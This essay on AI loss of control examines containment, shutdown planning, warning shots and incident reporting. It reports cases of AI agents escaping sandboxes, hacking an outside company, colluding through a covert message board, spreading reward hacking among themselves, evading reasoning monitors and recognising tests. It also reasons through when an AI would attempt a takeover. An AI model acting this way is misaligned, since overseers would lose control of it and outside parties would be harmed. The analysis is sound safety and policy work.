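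*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes the idea as hopeful but Vermeer and Heitzenrater's safeguards as weak. People have already defeated some of them. For example, Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers with no internet connection. Checking and upgrading defences might take years, which people would not have if AI improved quickly. There is also an enormous amount to protect, including weapons, food, water, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars, and a superintelligence might invent a weapon that nobody had thought to defend against.

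Even so, the essay points out that hardened infrastructure would help against any model, whoever built it. Alignment research lacks this advantage, because a well-aligned model does not protect anyone from a different model built by a careless company or a hostile government.

Gruetzemacher accepts that people would need an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage such a project. Because an AI needs only one route that everybody missed, hardening probably could not guarantee that a loss of control would stay recoverable, but it could raise the level of ability that an AI would need to make the loss permanent. This matters for the dispute between Barak and Yudkowsky. If progress is gradual, people could watch more generations of AI fail, and correct them, before one reached that level. If AI's abilities jumped far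 past that level, raising it might make no difference.

### A shutdown that people could survive

Hardening would help little if nobody were willing to shut anything down. Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down essential infrastructure could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He also claims that leaders would order a shutdown sooner if they knew society could withstand it.

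Preparation could make leaders willing to order a shutdown at a lower risk of extinction, by reducing the number of people it would kill. Suppose a shutdown would certainly stop a hostile AI but would kill 80 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity. Leaders who cared only about minimising deaths would order it once they put the chance of extinction above 1 per cent. If food reserves and backup generators cut the toll to 8 million, they would order it above 0.1 per cent. Real leaders would probably wait much longer in both cases, because they would have to answer for the deaths they caused and nobody would see the extinction they had prevented.

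Food may be the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on their findings. Medicine and electricity would need similar work. Most of these preparations would also help in a war or after a huge volcanic eruption, so the money would not be wasted if AI never escaped. They might also help with lesser AI failures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the world.

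Governments tend not to plan for measures they hope never to use. CSER's *Risk management in the UK* notes that Britain's pandemic influenza strategy included no plans for a lockdown, although lockdowns became one of the main responses to COVID-19. Ministers had to improvise in 2020, and schools closed at a few days' notice. Shutting down electricity without a plan would be far more dangerous, since hospitals and water pumps would need power back within hours.

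Gruetzemacher adds that an AI might decide against a takeover if it expected people to shut it down. This deterrence could work, but it could also encourage the AI to disable its shutdown switches first, or to wait until people depended on it too heavily to use them. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might risk a takeover anyway, though an early, desperate attempt would be better for people than a careful one later.

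Some forms of containment would be hard to justify however well people prepared. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, examined three ways of stopping a rogue AI worldwide. *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that all three have a mixed chance of success and could do serious collateral damage.

### What institutes and governments have prepared

Most of this planning dates from 2025 and 2026, and institutes approach it differently. RAND's work is mainly about coordination. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem. It recommended shared criteria, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a legal duty to report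 incidents.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looks more closely at what comes before an incident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and graded 12 scenarios by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to interrupt. They call the mildest cases "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, possibly at high cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The bounded and strict categories roughly match Gruetzemacher's cases where recovery is costly or impossible, except that Stix and colleagues leave out permanent disempowerment because it is hard to measure.

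They would start by limiting where companies and governments use AI, which tools it can reach and what it may do with them. For instance, an army might safely use AI to transcribe old documents, but not to choose targets. They expect these limits to loosen as AI becomes more useful. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI had enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if its goals were misaligned or it malfunctioned. Nobody could prove that a malfunction would never happen, so people would have to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

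"Perennial" defences would be hard to maintain. Even with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century. People would have to keep improving them by learning from small failures. Stix and colleagues also conclude that society will almost inevitably face a loss of control, which goes further than their argument supports. Some malfunction is nearly certain over a long enough period, but many would cause nothing worse than a blackout that engineers could repair.

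The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, has focused on what governments should do. In Gruetzemacher's summary of its 2026 work, one paper treats loss of control as a combination of an AI having the wrong goals, resisting correction and having enough power for this to matter. Another examines gaps in how the British government handles the risk. Two CLTR researchers had already argued that capable models might spread widely within a few years, and that governments should therefore prepare to respond to harm as well as try to prevent it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, which quotes them, raises the question of who would have the authority to declare an AI incident an international emergency.

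Governments have adopted much less than the institutes propose. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that Chinese officials are seriously considering AI catastrophes. California's law SB 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that leading AI developers must identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies covered by the code must assess and reduce. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

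Listing a danger and requiring companies to report it are sensible first steps, but they do not settle who may shut down a country's networks. Researchers in the United States had raised the problem by 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* proposed borrowing methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing.

RAND has at least rehearsed such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. Current and former US officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts took most of the others. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario,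 the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computers around the world and were taking over factories.

The players thought the government had little ability to shut down particular systems and had not done the thinking needed to plan for it. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, or what else would stop working as a result. Some systems belonged to private companies, and many of the robots might have come from abroad. Several players concluded that once the agents had spread so far, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

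### Knowing what to shut down

In the first half of that exercise, the players' main difficulty was that each explanation called for a different response. Some would have prepared for war if China had launched the attack, but if AI agents had launched it, the United States would have needed China's help at once to stop them from spreading. It could hardly prepare for war with China and seek its help at the same time. The players did find steps that made sense either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres, but these would only have given the players more time.

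Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and says the response should still work when both are poor. That is reasonable for an automatic circuit breaker, which can act on a sudden fall in prices without anyone knowing the cause. It is much less convincing for the most drastic measures, at the top of the escalation ladder. He says that shutting down essential services requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but admits that people may not be able to reach such confidence quickly.

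The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception, but an AI that was good at all three would be the least likely to reveal them. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify openly available models with little oversight, which makes detection harder. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher thinks only developers are likely to catch an adversarial AI while the problem is still confined to a single data centre, and he wants each developer to prepare its own plan.

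An adversary could also study the defence. If governments published the level of damage at which they would cut off networks, an AI could stay just below it, or make its attacks look like the work of criminals. It could also fake an emergency so that people shut down their own power. Keeping the plan secret would make this harder, but then fewer people could rehearse it or find its mistakes. Armies and central banks face the same trade-off, and they usually publish the outline and keep the details secret.

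Containment would be even harder if an AI had spread across many countries, because it would survive a shutdown in just one of them. Governments would have to cooperate within days or act on one another's territory without permission. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not address this problem.

### Recovery with and without an adversary

Most research on recovery concerns disasters that end on their own. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and others have studied how to feed people if an asteroid, a volcano or a nuclear war darkened the sky for years. Their ideas include growing mushrooms on dead trees and using bacteria to turn natural gas into protein. Researchers have also proposed refuges, isolated and well-stocked shelters whose occupants could start again if nearly everyone else died.

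These plans can work because the cause of the disaster does not react to them. Dust settles whether or not people take shelter, and although a virus can evolve, it does not do so in order to reach people who have isolated themselves. Survivors mainly need to last long enough, and a way of growing food in the dark works as well in the third year as in the first. An accidental loss of control might be similar. Once people had separated the systems that were driving one another out of control, they would have a huge amount to repair, but nothing would be trying to stop them.

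If a hostile AI were still active, waiting might not help. A refuge would protect people only as long as the AI failed to find it or ignored it. Rebuilding would make them easier to find, because power stations and radio transmitters are hard to hide. To recover quickly, they would also want computers and networks, which would be useful to the AI too. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control and recovery. A government that cut the power to contain an AI would therefore also cut off hospitals, food warehouses and the people searching for the AI.

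The surest form of neutralisation Gruetzemacher describes is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the networks and computers altogether. He doubts that people would do either unless the disaster had nearly destroyed them. If an AI were hiding, people would be more tempted to reconnect with each month that passed without any sign of it. People who never reconnected would be poorer, but they would still run their own affairs, so they would not be permanently disempowered.

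The AI might also face difficulties. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a network of rogue agents has escaped its developers and the public knows about it. The agents have not built a more powerful successor because they cannot be sure it would share their goals. While this alignment problem remained unsolved, people who still held most of the world's power stations and chip factories might be able to wear the agents down, though they would have no way of knowing how long they had.

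There are few historical examples of people regaining power from an opponent that was still strong, and many of them depended heavily on outside help. Resistance movements in occupied Europe hid people, gathered intelligence and sabotaged railways during the Second World War, but most of their countries regained their freedom only when Allied armies defeated Germany. If an AI took over some countries, those where people still held power could help the others regain control. This is a reason to keep some countries' power grids and communications separate enough that no single AI could take them all, even though separate systems cost more to run.

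## Would there be warnings, and would they be used?

Separate power grids would help only if people in one country understood what an AI had done to their neighbours and acted before it reached them. Most hopes for adaptation depend on warnings like this. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of a terminal outcome, that could prompt society to act. A near miss is a failure that could have led to a terminal outcome, but people stopped it or survived it.

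A warning works only if a dangerous AI fails visibly while people can still stop it, people understand the failure, and they act on what they learn. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance (a figure invented for illustration), all three would happen only about half the time.

### Would a dangerous AI fail while people could stop it?

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligences don't give warning shots. They think an AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could foil at the last second. Weaker AI systems would make mistakes, but these might not look very alarming, because an AI that is 10 per cent of the way to superintelligence does not destroy 10 per cent of the planet.

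But a weaker AI might gamble if it expected its developers to replace it. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of taking over today and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year, but has a 90 per cent chance of being replaced before then (all invented figures). Waiting would give it a 4 per cent chance (10 per cent of 40 per cent), so it does slightly better by trying now. It would probably fail, and people would get a very clear warning.

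This result is fragile because, as Barak acknowledged, the AI might be content to let a successor take over. If the successor would also have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, the first AI should wait as long as it thinks there is even a 3 per cent chance that the successor will share its goals. Developers who train each model to be much like the last may see fewer of these attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a warning shot is possible, but they think it would almost have to come from a much less capable AI, so people might learn little from it about superintelligence.

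AI systems have already failed visibly, though not by trying to take over. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them on isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its public models. The AI agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents had separate tasks and no permission to communicate, but they improvised a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

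These agents acted before they were likely to get away with it. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Others refused to take part. People could read this reasoning afterwards, stop the agents and study what had happened. The incident is fairly close to the kind that Kokotajlo said would make him more hopeful, and it supports those who expect dangerous abilities to become visible early. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that seeks power for itself and understands the consequences of a failed attempt.

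For now, people can see many AI failures. In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

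### Failures that tests can miss

OpenAI used the incident to build a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its instructions. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next major model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

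OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the new model may be better at recognising a test. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's safety tests, OpenAI accepts that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical essay about the card, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI treats as good news could be a warning sign, because the model can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning and evade monitors when researchers ask it to commit sabotage.

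The trend continued in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good test results harder to interpret, though they don't show that the model was hiding anything.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can spot the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe model would pass the test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 76 per cent. If a dangerous model can usually spot the test and would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 51 per cent.

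A test can also miss a fault that no model is trying to hide. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic check that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to get round the checks, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty check required.

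In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their code, and a program labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed the checks. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A developer who tested only agents working alone would have concluded that the model was mostly honest.

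Detecting cheating did not stop it from spreading. When Vaid had an AI reviewer check the work, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents helped much more, as long as they came early. In one experiment with a single cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But in another experiment, where the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

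Every task was a programming problem with one faulty check. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Cheating on such a problem is also very different from seizing power, and it does not always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules when it moved on to a second problem.

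Still, something similar happened outside the laboratory in the July incident, where OpenAI found that the agents had picked up goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Developers who want early warnings will have to test models in groups as well as alone.

### Would people understand the failure?

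On 27 January 1967, a fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling pipe. The cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the pressure inside stopped the crew from opening the hatch. NASA made changes, and six of its seven later attempts to land people on the Moon succeeded.

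Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA learned a lot from the Apollo 1 fire because its rocket almost worked already and its engineers understood every part. They say the same of American aviation, where investigators examine each crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and nobody finds out what went wrong inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was poisoning them.

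They wrote this in August 2025, and OpenAI's investigation a year later was better than the comparison suggests. It found that the 898 tasks in the hacking test included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. It also found that one model had sometimes been rewarded in training for similar cheating. Given these findings, it would be sensible to reward models for stopping and reporting that a task looks impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of training.

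But the investigation explains the circumstances of the failure better than the workings of the model. It is like knowing that a plane crashed in a storm but not which part broke. Pilots can still save lives by avoiding storms, but this is less useful if the next plane has a different weakness.

Outsiders had little time to check OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and focused mostly on one week in July. Air crash investigators often take more than a year and do not need the airline's permission to begin.

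OpenAI also had several earlier chances to understand what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents overloaded the system they were using as a message board. Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the people in charge did not realise how the agents had been using it. OpenAI restarted the tests, and within days the agents had a new board. OpenAI did not connect its own models to the attack until 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

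OpenAI could have prevented the break-in without reading a hidden plan. Different people had the relevant facts, but no one put them together. OpenAI says the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, but it was not running them on these tests.

Even people who agree about what happened can disagree about what it means. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Soares called the incident "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and said this will probably require global cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks it shows that every defender needs broad access to AI. OpenAI concluded that it needed better safeguards, and said it would slow its progress where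 necessary to keep those safeguards ahead of the risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares had expected this sort of disagreement. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, they wrote, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say the AI was too stupid to notice, and make the next one smarter.

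### Would people act?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning is the COVID-19 pandemic. Some biologists do gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious, and experts had worried for years that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been reason enough to ban the most dangerous research, which few scientists do and which has brought little benefit. Yet in August 2025 that research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

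Some supporters of a halt to AI development have tried to work out what makes a warning shot effective. They say it has to come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People also have to blame AI for it, turn against further AI development as a result, and have a workable response ready. The table applies these conditions to COVID-19, as a warning about gain-of-function research, and to the July incident.

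| Condition | COVID-19 | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early enough | Yes, for preventing later pandemics | Yes, because people could still stop the agents |
| Strong impression | Yes, because millions died | Weak, because the damage was limited |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Surprising | Yes, for most people | Yes for the public, but less so inside OpenAI |
| Clear cause | No, because the origin is still in dispute | Yes, because OpenAI confirmed it |
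| Turned people against the source | Partly, but the issue became political | Partly, but some people wanted more AI for defence |
| Response ready | Yes, a ban on a small field of research | Partly, with little agreement on what to do |

By these standards, the AI incident was a clearer warning than COVID-19 but much less frightening. Fear seems to depend more on how much an attack disrupts people's lives than on how sophisticated it is. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

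A frightening event can also push people in the wrong direction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans spent heavily on science and education to catch up, rather than slowing the development of rockets. They might react the same way if a rival country's AI caused the first major disaster.

How governments respond to a disaster depends heavily on which policies people have already prepared. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials had already wanted to do this. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the AI responsible was nowhere near superintelligent, but only if people in several governments had a plan ready.

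In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to earlier warning signs, such as AI systems lying or trying to escape in experiments, as more or less a shrug. The response in 2026 was stronger. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic also paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress from both parties proposed a law that would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch. The law would let the Department of Homeland Security order the companies to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Senators from both parties later demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

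But OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only six weeks after it disclosed the incident. On 20 September, another of its models escaped from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

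OpenAI had learned from the summer, when it took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. In September it noticed the failure within minutes, paused training again, and decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. But noticing a failure is of limited use if the shutdown switch doesn't work, and faster detection in one company's training runs doesn't show that anyone could spot a subtler loss of control. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

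Repeated failures can also become routine. Engineers learn something from each one, but each may also make the next seem less urgent. An OpenAI employee told Harry Booth of Time that from outside the company the July incident looked like a big warning shot, but that inside it "related incidents have been happening for a while". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) adds that a model at Anthropic had already gained unauthorised access, which the company realised when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

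### Reporting near misses

A warning can fail because it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. In 1976, the American aviation authorities set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which crews could report their own mistakes. It usually protects them from penalties for accidental violations, which gives them a reason to report.

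The first laws on AI incidents require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The deadlines are short, but few incidents qualify. According to Booth, companies have to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These laws therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose the July incident. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

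A high threshold spares companies and officials paperwork about trivial faults, and it makes officials less likely to miss the few incidents that matter among tens of thousands. But it also excludes most of the failures that people could learn from without much harm. The United crew's near miss killed nobody and damaged nothing, yet the TWA crew needed to know about it. A high threshold also leaves a company to judge how dangerous its own incident was.

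European law may not fill the gap. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Reports can also come late. An OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June 2026, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot. Delangue has called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the shutdown bill (The New York Sun, *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, 2026).

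### How five warnings could all fail

Suppose there are five warnings before any AI system can take over, and people have a 50 per cent chance of acting on each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that people act on none of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Anyone who expects many visible failures, as Barak does, can reasonably find this reassuring.

Now add a 20 per cent chance that a single shared cause hides all five warnings. The chance of missing every one becomes

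0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5⁵) = 22.5 per cent

Nearly all of the chance of missing every warning comes from the shared cause, so extra warnings barely help. With ten warnings instead of five, the chance of missing them all would still be just over 20 per cent. With five warnings, halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it to about 13 per cent.

Several things could hide many warnings at once. Models might learn to recognise the kinds of test that every company uses. If most developers relied on reading models' written reasoning, a model that kept its plans out of that reasoning could get past all of them. If companies used copies of one AI to monitor another, the copies might share a blind spot. Every company might also have the same commercial reason to call its failures minor.

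The best protection is to use several different kinds of checks. Companies could combine monitors that read a model's reasoning with others that watch only its actions, have models from different developers check one another, and let outsiders investigate. Vaid's results give some support for mixing models, since one model reported the fault that most of the others exploited.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because people who catch one warning may go back and find others that they missed. After the July incident, OpenAI examined its agents' earlier behaviour and found signs that it should have acted on in May. Such a review depends on people catching at least one warning, but a single clear failure can be enough to prompt it.

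### What would settle the question

Evidence that AI systems gamble early would be fairly easy to recognise. Researchers might catch a model deliberately trying to gain lasting power, despite poor odds, because it expected its developers to replace it. Several such cases from different companies would count strongly against the view that dangerous AI will wait for better odds. It would be much worse news if researchers found that an old model had wanted to take over but had behaved well because it understood that it would probably fail.

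Never seeing such an attempt would be weak evidence of safety, because a safe model and one waiting for a better opportunity would both behave well. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary work would be more useful. If misbehaviour fell as much in real use as in tests, developers would probably be fixing the underlying faults. If it fell only in tests, the models would probably be learning to recognise tests. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, which could help with this comparison as long as the reasoning stays honest.

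Investigators could show that they understand a failure by using their explanation to predict which conditions would make the next model break its rules, then letting an independent group test the prediction. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's own test is modest evidence for the company's explanation. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had designed the test and the model had not detected that it was being tested.

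Willingness to act is the easiest part to observe because it doesn't require looking inside an AI. The best sign would be a company or government stopping a profitable project after a near miss that hurt nobody, and restarting it only once independent investigators were satisfied. The pauses of 2026 were a start, but the companies chose when to begin and end them. A law requiring companies to report near misses would also be encouraging, especially if it passed despite their lobbying against it.

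## Can institutions react before people lose the power to act?

When people lose power to AI in stages, they can adapt only if their response arrives while they still have the means to carry it out. For example, a law on reporting near misses would come too late if it passed in 2035 and people had lost control of AI in 2033. Whether a response arrives in time depends on how long institutions need to notice a problem, agree on an answer and put it into practice, and on how long people have before they can no longer take back the power they have handed over.

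The longer an institution waits to react, the less time it has left and the longer its response takes. Suppose a tax office hands its work to AI. After a year, it could return to the old system by recalling its staff. After ten years, it would have to recruit and train thousands of people, with few experienced officials left to teach them.

If the pace of change increases, institutions can have less time to react than they expected. Suppose a government needs four years to pass and enforce a law, and at today's pace people would lose the power to reverse course in ten years. The government could wait six years before starting. But if the pace doubles at the end of year two, the remaining eight years of change take only four, and the deadline moves to year six. The government would then have to start at once. If it took six months to notice the faster pace, it would finish six months too late.

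### Why the reversal clock is hard to read

Institutions can look up how long their past responses took, but they have no record of how long a loss of power to AI stays reversible, because no society has yet experienced one. People can also make a choice hard to undo without deciding to. *Why do we need social singularity?* attributes this to sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with what others use, citing railway gauges as an example. Britain's parliament settled on a standard gauge in 1846, but the Great Western Railway, which had built much wider track, did not convert the last of it until 1892. The company could still convert its track after 46 years because it had plenty of workers who knew how to lay it.

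People often discover that they have lost an ability only when they try to use it. A hospital might own a backup generator for years before staff find out, during a power cut, that it doesn't start. A government could discover too late that it still had the right to overrule an AI but could no longer do so in practice. To find out sooner, it would have to switch off something useful, and the more it depended on the AI, the less it would want to try.

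A company can struggle to tell whether it has crossed a numerical threshold, even with all the internal data. Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets such a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic would cross it if progress were twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI were plausibly the reason.

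In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal opinion, thought it already had.

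METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI research and development had sped up at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. But their estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders could check little of the basis for METR's conclusion.

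All these people were arguing about a written threshold, but no one has written down the point at which people could no longer reverse course.

### How fast AI is improving

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is measured after the first stage of training, before developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

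The record covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before that February and has fallen by about 14 per cent a year since.

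Loss leaves out everything that models learn in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Anyone who had watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress in those years. The same post quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so the loss curve can't show how close a dangerous ability is.

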